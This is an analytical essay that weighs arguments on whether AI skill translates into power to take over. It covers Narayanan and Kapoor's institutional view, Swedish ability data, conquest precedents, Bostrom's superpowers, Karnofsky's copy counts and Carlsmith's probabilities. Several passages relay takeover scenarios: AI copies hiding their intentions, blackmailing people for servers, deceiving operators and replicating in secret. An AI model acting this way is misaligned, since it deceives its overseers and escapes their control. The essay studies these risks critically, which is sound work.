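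Tests of skill provide evidence about a, and usually much less about p and o. Even if we knew all three perfectly, we could not use a definition of intelligence to derive T from them. Suppose a system finds 90 per cent of the security flaws that examiners have planted in a set of programs. One expert might conclude that its takeover capability, from an ordinary office network, is 30 per cent, and another that it is one in a million. They could agree about the test result and the meaning of every word, but disagree about how many important networks have such flaws, how quickly the owners would notice an intruder, and how far controlling a computer would let the system control the people who can unplug it.

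Each of these is an empirical question, and evidence could move the estimate up or down. Nobody can measure T directly by letting a system try to take over the world, so any estimate has to extrapolate from smaller contests, where the stakes are lower and the defenders may be less alert. We also can't assume that T rises steadily with skill. Someone who knows nine digits of a ten-digit combination can open the lock in under a minute by trying the ten possibilities for the remaining digit, but someone who knows only two is, for practical purposes, no closer to opening it than someone who knows none.

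## The view that power comes from institutions, trust and tools

A system's ability to take over depends on its skills, its position and its opposition, and only its skills are part of the system itself. Some critics of the takeover argument think the other two matter so much that we should ask what people will let AI do rather than how intelligent it will become. They doubt the power premise under any definition of intelligence, because they don't think humans got their power from individual intelligence.

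### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that power is what matters, and define it as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern humans can change the planet's climate and Stone Age humans couldn't, although the two differ very little biologically. We gained that power through knowledge, tools and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with our distant ancestors. This isn't Bostrom's sense of the word, since our brains have barely changed.

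Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of power is slightly too broad. Cyanobacteria oxygenated the atmosphere more than two billion years ago, a bigger change than any government has made, but people don't usually think of them as powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor presumably mean the ability to change one's environment in ways one chooses, which is close to what Pitkin and Morriss meant by the power to do things.

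Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about takeover as a chain with two links. Growing capabilities lead AI systems to acquire more power, and growing power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. On their account, people who fear superintelligence have little hope of breaking the first link, so they work on the second by trying to give powerful systems harmless goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather break the first link by stopping capable systems from acquiring much power.

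They think we can do this because of how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They cite self-driving cars as a real example, where Waymo was cautious and now leads on safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Engineers can also limit a system's access to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and make its actions reversible.

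They admit that this doesn't always work. Social media companies gave recommendation algorithms great influence over what people see, and competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on them more. When a car crashes, people know whom to blame, but researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms have done. So people are better at withholding power from systems that fail visibly than from those whose failures are hard to trace.

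In a later guide on the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi take a similar view. They mock writers who treat artificial general intelligence as an alkahest (the alchemists' universal solvent) that will dissolve human institutions.

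But greater skill can help a system overcome limits outside it, just as better climbers get up more cliffs. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use superintelligence on these limits, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor also need to show that greater ability wouldn't help much against laws, procedures and vested interests. That may be true of air traffic control, which many able people have failed to modernise, but it doesn't follow just from the limits being outside the system.

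They also remark that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". One version of it would be a tautology. Suppose someone claims that AI systems get only the power people grant them, and when a system steals a password, says that people granted it access by leaving the password unguarded. No theft could then count against the claim, just as no defeat could count against the claim that a superintelligence always wins by definition.

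Narayanan and Kapoor don't defend that version. In a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson in May 2026, they say that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. Their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. A system attempting takeover would be an attacker. If hospitals and banks are slow to buy software, that would limit the power AI systems gain with permission, but it would do much less to stop a system that breaks in.

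### Authority, trust and firms

Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us about power, because their designers isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In the real world, he says, power comes more from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and the government gives him a lot of authority.

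This view explains why a president has power, but not how a particular person became president. In 2014 Trump held no public office, and the authority he now has was open to any eligible citizen who could win an election. If winning takes skill, then skill is one source of authority, and the question is how large a source it is.

Patel also distinguishes individuals from groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, lies in an unmarked pauper's grave. But Britain had many people like him, and this helped it build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal capitalist way, and thinks this more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone else.

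His forecast moves the danger without removing it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), who founded the research project AI Impacts, rewrites the usual argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI system" and points out that it fits rather well. Companies pursue goals that differ from ours, and they can do things no individual can. But we don't generally expect them to end civilisation, so she thinks the argument proves too much unless its proponents can name a relevant difference between companies and AI systems.

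One difference she considers is that companies consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent. Employees leak documents, refuse orders, go on strike and have children who will live in the same world. An automated firm would have few employees or none. If such firms came to run most of the economy, and their owners could no longer understand or redirect them, humans might lose control even if no single machine had outwitted them. Someone who accepts Patel's account of power could therefore still accept a version of the power premise that applies to populations of AI systems in the positions that firms and officials now hold.

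### What one clever mind could add

Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but almost all of that intelligence was other people's. Grace concludes that a machine with human-level intelligence and nothing else would do about as well as Alice.

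A machine connected to our society would do better, but how much better would depend on what Grace calls affordances, the things society lets it do. People's power varies enormously depending on whether they have a job, a vote, a salary, an audience or the presidency. An AI system might have none of these. If a company sells the system's work and keeps the money, the owners grow richer and the system may gain nothing.

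Grace also thinks people confuse what a human can do with what a human society can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might contribute a lot to one research project, but we shouldn't expect it to produce better weapons than a hundred thousand people could, and certainly not across many fields at once.

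In a footnote, she describes an important exception. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten. Society as a whole can't solve a ten either, so the first machine that can will surpass both the best human and humanity as a whole. Extra people help a great deal when a task can be divided into parts, as building a bomb can, but much less when it needs one insight. How far a single mind could get would therefore depend on how much of a takeover consists of tasks that can be divided and how much requires a few insights that nobody else has had.

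People will also have AI tools of their own. Grace notes that an AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with image-generating software in late 2022. The agent would still have some advantages. There may be no tool that matches all its abilities, it can keep the final goal in view at every step, and it doesn't lose time to work passing between person and tool. Grace thinks this saved time matters most for brief, fast tasks. For example, someone who multiplies quickly in her head has an edge over a calculator user at the supermarket, but not when choosing a mortgage.

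This helps defenders who have time to think. A cyberattack can be over in minutes, so a person who must read and approve a tool's advice may act too late, even if the tool is as capable as the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people handle such cases by narrowly automating the part that must be fast, as in nuclear reactors, while keeping control of the whole system.

Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

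### How able are powerful people?

If skill leads to power, powerful people should be more able than others. Sweden is a good place to check, because for decades it tested nearly all young men for military service. At about eighteen they took a cognitive test, and a psychologist interviewed them to judge qualities such as leadership and resistance to stress. Scores range from 1 to 9, with a mean of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

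In "Who Becomes a Politician?" (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and four colleagues matched these scores to records of Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament. Politicians scored higher than the population on both cognitive ability and leadership, and those in higher offices tended to score higher still. They also scored higher than their own brothers, so family background can't be the whole explanation. They came fairly evenly from rich and poor homes.

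The advantage was modest, however. Even members of parliament averaged less than one standard deviation above the population, and Grace describes elected representatives as "a slightly shifted curve". If a group's scores follow a bell curve and average two-thirds of a standard deviation above the population, about a quarter of its members are below the population average.

Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer used the same kind of data in "Are CEOs Born Leaders?" (2018), which covers more than a million men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, and in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height combined. But for each such chief executive, many other managers had better combinations of traits and never got the job. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer conclude that these traits help but are far from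 sufficient.

Critics of the power premise can point out that about 170,000 men in a million are in the top 17 per cent for ability, and nearly all of them run no large organisation. But if half of chief executives come from that group and half from the other 83 per cent, a man in the top group is (0.50/0.17) ÷ (0.50/0.83), or about five, times as likely to become one. For the top 5 per cent on the combined measure, the ratio is about 19. High ability can therefore make a person many times more likely to reach a powerful position, while the chance remains very small because there are so few such positions.

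The jump from 5 to 19 also suggests that the cognitive test missed much of what matters, though some of the jump may be due to height. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would presumably be good at dealing with people as well as solving puzzles, so the cognitive scores alone probably understate what its skills would be worth.

The income advantage of high intelligence also seems modest. Grace cites very rough estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, which is useful but too little to buy military power.

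A defender of the power premise may answer that people are too alike for any of this to matter. Perhaps all humans occupy a tiny stretch of the range of possible minds, and power would follow intelligence if the gaps were larger. Grace replies with chess. Players' strengths are measured in Elo points, and she puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points. The formula behind the ratings gives the weaker player an expected score of

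1/(1 + 10^(2000/400)) = 1/100,001,

or about one point in a hundred thousand games. The human range is therefore easily wide enough for skill to be decisive at chess. Nothing comparable happens in Swedish politics, where people with average scores regularly win elections.

This is evidence that politics, at least in a stable democracy, doesn't reward test scores as chess rewards skill at chess. But all these men were competing for jobs under rules that courts and police enforced, and none was trying to seize the state. The studies are therefore better evidence about how an AI system might rise within institutions than about what would happen if it attacked them.

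### Clever people and clever countries

Patel cites the economist Garett Jones to support his distinction between individuals and groups. He says that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals, but average IQ is strongly correlated with outcomes among nations. Jones explains this in *Hive Mind* (2015) by arguing that intelligence benefits the people around those who have it. For example, societies with higher scores save and cooperate more.

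The difference between the two correlations is weaker evidence for this than it seems. One person's income depends a good deal on luck, which averages out over millions of people. National income would therefore track national scores more closely than individual income tracks individual scores, even if clever people did nothing to raise their neighbours' incomes.

A better test is how much income rises with each extra IQ point. Jones has used estimates of about 1 per cent for a person's wages and about 6 per cent for a country's income per head. Over 15 points, these compound to about 16 per cent for wages and 140 per cent for national income per head. If both estimates were right and higher scores caused the higher incomes, most of the benefit of a person's intelligence would go to society rather than to that person.

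Both conditions are in doubt. Many of the comparisons rely on national IQ tables compiled by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, which include small and unrepresentative samples and fill some gaps with figures from neighbouring countries. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues systematically reviewed the evidence in 2010, estimated the average at about 80, and questioned whether the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe. Wealth can also raise scores through better schools, nutrition and health, so causation may run from income to IQ. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann have found a strong association between economic growth and scores on international school tests. Those data are sounder, but they measure what pupils have learned, and the direction of causation is again uncertain.

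The weaker claim that inventors keep only part of the value they create doesn't depend on national IQ, and Trevithick illustrates it well. But he was poor partly because he couldn't make others pay for his inventions. An AI system that kept its discoveries secret, or managed the firm selling them, might keep more of the value.

### Small groups that seized large states

Small groups of outsiders have also taken over societies in which they held no office. In "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover" (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses three cases from the early sixteenth century to argue that a faction can sometimes gain a decisive advantage with a small share of the resources.

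- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. By August 1521 he held Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people.
- Francisco Pizarro met the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532. He had 168 men and the emperor had an army of tens of thousands nearby, but Pizarro took him prisoner.
- Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and made Portugal a dominant naval power in the Indian Ocean with a few thousand men at most.

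These men had some better technology, such as steel, horses or ships with heavy guns, and experience of conquest that their opponents lacked, but they did not belong to a more intelligent species. Kokotajlo concludes from this that an AI system might not need an overwhelming lead.

Historians usually give the Spaniards less credit. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses disease and the divisions among indigenous peoples. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac within months of his accession. In the army that besieged Tenochtitlan, indigenous allies, including the Aztecs' old enemies the Tlaxcalans, outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir, and Atahualpa had only just won the civil war that followed.

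Disease doesn't explain Afonso's victories, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But he had local help, including from Timoji, a Hindu privateer who encouraged him to attack Goa. Even if the Tlaxcalans did most of the fighting in Mexico, it ended up belonging to Spain, partly because Cortés was good at holding a coalition together and partly because Spain kept sending ships, men and officials after Tenochtitlan fell.

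Pizarro's case bears most directly on Patel's view. Atahualpa's subjects continued to obey him in captivity, and for months they brought gold and silver to Cajamarca on his orders. Pizarro had no legitimacy in Peru, but he held captive a ruler who did. Power in the Inca state did come from authority and trust, and so much of it depended on one man that 168 soldiers could capture a great deal of it in an afternoon.

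We remember these expeditions because they succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with several hundred men, and only four of those who marched inland are known to have survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. Anyone estimating an AI system's chances from the history of conquest should count the failures too.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on LessWrong, argues from history that when a "significantly smarter and better organized agent" arrives, it typically rebuilds the environment to suit itself, and the original inhabitants can't undo the result. The conquests are good evidence for the claim about better organized agents but provide little evidence about smarter ones, because both sides had the same kind of brain. They do show that a group that starts without office or trust can still win, especially against divided opponents.

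### Brains and culture

Bostrom argued that humans dominate gorillas because we have cleverer brains, so a machine with a much better brain should dominate us. Grace doubts the first step and thinks humans are powerful largely because we share our meagre discoveries and save them up over generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the fullest defence of this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

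One of his examples comes from Australia, where the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. When the explorers later tried to live on nardoo they had gathered and ground themselves, they wasted away, probably because they skipped preparation steps that make it safe. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived. The explorers were no less intelligent than their hosts, but they lacked the knowledge their hosts had inherited.

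An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2007, compared 105 children aged about two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks involving space, quantity and tools, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about a third. The clearest human advantage before schooling seems to be in learning from others.

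Henrich uses a simple model to show how much this could matter. Imagine two large populations in which people can either invent a useful tool or copy it from friends. The "geniuses" each have a one in ten chance of inventing it but have only one friend to learn from. The "butterflies" have a one in a thousand chance but have ten friends. Copying from a friend who has the tool works half the time. If i is the chance of inventing it and k is the number of friends, the proportion p who have the tool settles where

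p = i + (1 − i) × [1 − (1 − p/2)^k].

The first term covers those who invent the tool, and the second covers those who don't invent it but copy it from at least one friend. The value of p is 18 per cent for the geniuses and 99.9 per cent for the butterflies, even though the butterflies are a hundred times worse at inventing.

The model leaves out inventions that butterflies would never make, like Grace's problem of difficulty ten. It also assumes the ability to copy, which requires a capable brain. In the early 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. She learned a good deal but never began to speak. So individual intelligence and culture are partly complementary explanations of human dominance. Our brains let us accumulate culture, which other apes can hardly do, and that accumulation explains most of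 the rest of our dominance.

The cultural explanation weakens the comparison with gorillas. If a change in brains mattered so much because it made culture possible, a further improvement may not bring another advantage of the same size, since humans already have culture. But AI systems could still be powerful. They can read much of what humanity has written, and engineers can in principle give whatever one copy learns to a million others. In Henrich's terms, they could be geniuses with many friends. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will easily beat humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, but she adds that some knowledge may not be available online, such as the habits people pick up by living in a society or the know-how built into a factory.

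### How AI systems could gain position

If power depends on an agent's position, it matters how easily AI systems could gain a powerful one. They might do so through skill, since people give trust partly in response to good work and persuasive talk. Grace imagines a future in which AI systems have no property, votes or wages, and people treat them with suspicion. Even there, she sees a constant risk that they will talk people into handing them power, perhaps by claiming to be an oppressed minority. People disagree about how persuasive such systems could become.

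People might also hand over authority simply because they benefit from doing so. Grace thinks distrust will slow this down, because nobody can yet verify what an AI system values, and an employer may prefer a slightly worse worker who is known to be safe. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a person has to approve every decision an AI system makes, the person either approves them without scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor. They propose audits, monitoring and automatic limits instead, though these preserve human authority only if somebody has the time, knowledge and incentive to use them.

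The AI Futures Project argues that they look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any formal decision by their hospitals. The three groups that matter most in its scenario are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories already use their own models and face little regulation. In a survey of government employees, 51 per cent said they used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

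These figures measure how widely people use AI, not how much authority it has. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance. One conversation could supply a government with a tariff policy, and the Project suspects that something like this happened in 2025, which the government denies. An adviser whom a ruler can dismiss may have influence without authority, but how often the ruler asks for advice doesn't show whether he could still dismiss the adviser.

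The two sides disagree most about the armed forces, but they hardly address each other's arguments there. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different pressures. Yet an army is the institution best placed to overrule the others. If a military put AI systems in charge of weapons and communications, those systems would gain a strong position without having to win the public's trust.

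### Copies that don't need to trust each other

Patel assumes that anyone who wants power needs many other people to cooperate. One reader of his essay objected that an AI system could cooperate with itself. Thousands of nearly identical copies might pursue their shared goals in ways humans would find hard to prevent or even detect. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) similarly expects superintelligent systems to form groups much larger and more effective than any group of people.

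Suppose a coup needs 100 people and each has a 2 per cent chance of informing the police. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody informs is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. If they are replaced by 100 copies of one system that all make the same decision, that chance rises to 98 per cent. Human institutions get a lot of their safety from disagreement between people, and using copies would remove much of it.

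Real copies wouldn't be this uniform, because they would have different tasks and information. A copy that cares about finishing its own task may have no reason to help another with a different one. Copies of the same design also share its weaknesses, and defenders could study a captured copy to look for them. A trick that fools one copy may fool them all. The copies also need computers to run on, and unless they have already taken control of the hardware, they depend on the people who own it and pay for its electricity.

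### Whether advanced AI absorbs power

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as the latest in a long line of tools that have made people more powerful. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, thinks the comparison fails as AI becomes more autonomous. In *Control Inversion*, he argues that a sufficiently intelligent, general and autonomous system would absorb power rather than give it to its users as a tool does, so the countries and companies racing to build one would lose control of it.

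He illustrates the idea with an analogy that Clark, in *Import AI 435*, finds quite persuasive. In it, you are the chief executive of a company but live at a fiftieth of its speed. While you sleep for eight hours, your staff experience 400 hours, or ten working weeks. They may wish you well, but they can't wait that long for every signature, so they find ways to manage without you. You keep your title and office but no longer make the real decisions.

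In this analogy, Aguirre accepts that power depends on institutions and describes how an institution could transfer power to its faster members without a rebellion, even if none of them is cleverer than the chief executive. On this point, Aguirre's view is closer to Patel's than to the idea of one mind outwitting the world.

He also makes the stronger claim that controlling a superintelligence is a contest with something faster, more strategic and more capable than we are, and that we would lose "regardless of initial constraints". Taken literally, this means that the system could win from every position, which is false. If he means only the constraints that developers are likely to use, he has to explain how the system would overcome them, and calling it "more capable" does not explain this.

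Slow people sometimes control fast ones. A company's board may meet only a few times a year and know far less about the business than the chief executive does, but it can still dismiss her because others who work at her speed will carry out the decision. The bank stops accepting her signature, the lawyers file the papers and the security guard takes her pass. If AI systems did all of those jobs too, the board's vote would have an effect only if the systems chose to act on it.

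## Takeover arguments that name the abilities required

An argument for the power premise can avoid assuming its conclusion if it gives a doubter five things to check:

1. Abilities described without mentioning victory. "It finds exploitable flaws in most large programs within an hour" will do, but "it can get into any network it wants" won't.
2. The system's starting position.
3. The opposition, including defenders who have AI systems of their own.
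4. A causal account of how those abilities would overcome that opposition from that position.
5. Observations that would count against the argument.

Whether an AI could take over depends on its abilities, its position and the opposition it faces. Observations matter because someone who believes in AI takeover could otherwise explain away any well-behaved machine by saying it was biding its time.

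The causal account can leave out details and still be checked. A security consultant can tell a shopkeeper that thieves will probably come through the back door, because the lock is cheap and the alarm covers only the front. She doesn't know who they are or which night they will come, but he can check the lock. If she said only that master thieves can get in anywhere, he would learn how she defines "master thief" but nothing about his shop.

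Swoboda and colleagues use a definition in place of a list of abilities. They discuss the objection that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence, for example because it would depend on us for electricity and chips. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice a machine trying to exterminate them and turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer by repeating Bostrom's definition. They say that because a superintelligence exceeds us in virtually all domains, it exceeds us at planning and persuasion too, and so would probably find ways to get resources without our help. This answer should persuade only readers who already expect engineers to build a machine with those abilities.

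Takeover arguments are stronger when they specify methods. The system might make money by high-frequency trading, shape opinion with deepfakes, enter military networks through undiscovered flaws, and keep back-up copies in many places. We can investigate each of these methods. For example, a trader needs an account and competes with others who also have fast computers. Anyone hiding a back-up of a very large model has to find machines big enough to run it.

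### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's six "cognitive superpowers" are the best-known attempt to list the abilities a machine would need to take over. For each one, he lists the skills involved and their uses. Hacking, for instance, means finding and exploiting security flaws, which a machine could do to steal money or escape from an isolated computer. Examiners can measure this skill without letting the machine steal or escape.

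Strategising is a harder case. The skills are planning, forecasting, setting priorities and working out how to reach distant goals, and one of the uses Bostrom lists is overcoming intelligent opposition. If we count that use as part of the skill, a machine with this superpower beats its opponents by definition, and saying that it would win is a tautology. If we separate the skill from its use, how much good planning helps against a given enemy is a factual question, since even a brilliant staff officer can lose if the army has run out of ammunition.

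We can hardly test strategic skill without an opponent, but the test can be a different contest from the one we want to predict, such as the war games that officers have played for two centuries. A machine that won nearly all such games from an equal start would have shown strategic skill, but we still wouldn't know whether it could beat a real army while operating from a data centre.

Bostrom also describes a scenario that combines these abilities. Researchers build a machine that becomes better than they are at improving AI. It improves itself, gains the other superpowers, makes a plan and hides its intentions. It then strikes, perhaps with tiny hidden factories that release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots all over the world at once. He warns readers not to focus on the details, since a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan.

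This story has a starting position and a rough causal account, but very little opposition, because one machine is so far ahead that nobody else has anything comparable. If several developers reached similar abilities within months, the machine would have to hide its factories from defenders with equally good tools for finding them. Slow progress shared among many developers would therefore count against the story. Technical evidence has less effect, because if chemists showed that the factories couldn't work, a believer could reply that the machine would have used another method.

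### The limits of prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asks whether a machine could improve itself so dramatically by rewriting its own code. He accepts for the sake of argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so his objection is to the existence premise. He starts from Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence,

dI/dt = O/R,

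where O is the effort going into improvement and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to being improved. If a machine works on itself, O rises with I. When R stays constant, growth is exponential. But R might rise too, because the machine would find the easy improvements first. To see how much this matters, let O equal I and start I at 1. If R stays at 1, I passes 22,000 after ten units of time. If R rises in step with I, it reaches only 11.

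Benthall then looks at prediction, which several of the superpowers require. A hacker has to predict how a network will respond, and a manipulator has to predict how a person will. In his model, the machine gives each hypothesis a prior probability and updates it as data come in. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better priors before it has seen any data. Any other improvement requires better data, which it has to get from the outside world. He concludes that a machine can't produce an intelligence explosion through self-modification alone.

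This proves that there is a ceiling but not how high it is. A machine could surpass every human forecaster and still be far from perfect accuracy. It might also buy hardware or run experiments, and Benthall agrees that these depend on its surroundings. How well a machine can manipulate a minister also depends partly on whether it can read her messages, so even the abilities on Bostrom's list aren't wholly separate from the machine's position. Benthall's analysis bears on the power premise in this way, though he doesn't pursue the point.

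In a chaotic system such as the weather, more data can help surprisingly little, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. Since 2^10 is 1,024, the forecast lasts ten days. Instruments a thousand times as precise would extend it to twenty days, and instruments a million times as precise to thirty. A cleverer forecaster with the same instruments can't recover information that they never recorded.

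Single neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this makes people's decisions unpredictable. If it does, a plan that relies on what a particular general will decide in three months could fail however clever the planner is. But many plans don't need long forecasts. We can't predict next month's weather, but we can build a roof that protects us whether or not it rains. A good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers without calculating its whole path. A machine that could watch events and correct its course would need to predict only a little way ahead at each step. Defenders could make even these short predictions harder by choosing at random which servers to inspect.

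### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers AI systems that can do whatever a person working remotely could do. His argument doesn't require them to have superpowers. He asks what would happen if they coordinated to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they might want to.

His answer depends on how many of them there would be. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first such system takes 10^30 computer operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used in training could then run copies for a total of

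10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years.

That is roughly 300 million copies running for a year each, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and multiply.

Current training runs are much smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its model Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. With Karnofsky's running cost, the same sum gives

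5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^14 = 5 × 10^12 seconds, or about 160,000 years.

This is 1/2,000 as many copies, about the number of people who work at one large technology company. Later models may have used more. If the largest training run quadrupled every year, it would take about five and a half years to grow from 5 × 10^26 to 10^30.

Copies may also need less computing power than Karnofsky assumed. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of text, that it produces. A model with 100 billion active parameters that produces 50 tokens a second would therefore perform 10^13 operations per second, which would allow 1.6 million copies. This is closer to the forecast in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances by about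 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, a million instances could do the thinking of 10 to 100 million people, although Amodei notes that they may have to wait for the physical world or for other software.

The answer therefore depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives. Other things being equal, the sooner it arrives, the smaller its initial population should be, because there will be less hardware to run it on.

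The larger side doesn't always win. In 1901 the British ruled India, which had nearly 300 million people and fewer than 200,000 Europeans. They had organisation, weapons and a great many Indian soldiers and officials. So an AI takeover might fail with 300 million copies or succeed with 160,000.

Karnofsky describes how the copies might improve their position. People own the servers and could switch them off, so the copies would need a headquarters. They might bribe or blackmail people into renting property for them, or fool a company into thinking its servers were busy with ordinary work. Once they had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. If people ran only a few copies, one of them might break into other servers and multiply in secret.

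Karnofsky's account of the opposition is weaker. He argues that a balance of power between many companies and governments with AI wouldn't protect us if the AI systems, including most of those people were relying on for help, worked together against humans. He is therefore openly assuming that the defenders lose their AI. It's plausible that hundreds of millions of skilled, united AI workers with no AI against them would be a grave threat. But his conclusion doesn't carry over to a conflict in which a third of the copies reported the plot.

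He expects the copies to behave well most of the time while they wait for an opportunity, but to cause a few scattered incidents. If he is right, we would learn little from a year with few or no incidents. We would learn more by testing whether copies with different tasks cooperate against their owners, and whether they can hide a large computation from the people who run the servers.

### A separate probability for disempowerment

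*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) comes closest to supplying all five things. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities that plan and understand how power works | 65% |
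| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

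Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5 per cent. If Carlsmith had treated disempowerment as certain once powerful systems were seeking power and doing great damage, the total would have been about 13 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning and communicating, and excludes broader notions such as "achieving objectives". He says a system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as research, hacking and persuasion. This definition uses power only to select the tasks, so a system could excel at them and still be powerless. Carlsmith says that some systems with advanced capability might not be very threatening. He also avoids defining the systems by their ability to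 transform the world, because that is the result he is trying to forecast.

A summary can easily lose this distinction. Carlsmith's abstract calls the systems in the first step "relevantly powerful". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, suggests that critics could challenge this step by doubting that anyone can build systems "powerful enough to disempower humanity" by 2070. On Carlsmith's definitions, much of that doubt belongs with the 40 per cent for disempowerment. If we move it to the first step, we must lower the 65 per cent and raise the 40 per cent to avoid counting the same doubt twice. Thorstad's own objection is that an agent may want some power without wanting it enough to disempower everyone else.

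Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who classify the ways humanity might survive AI, also combine skill with power. One of their "survival stories" is a technical plateau. In a reply to critics, they say that if fairly weak AI systems caused human extinction over hundreds of years, this wouldn't count as a plateau, since the systems would have been powerful enough to do it. Their test for a plateau is whether AI can destroy us, even though the word suggests that progress has stopped. So evidence that AI will keep getting more skilled isn't enough to rule out a plateau in their sense.

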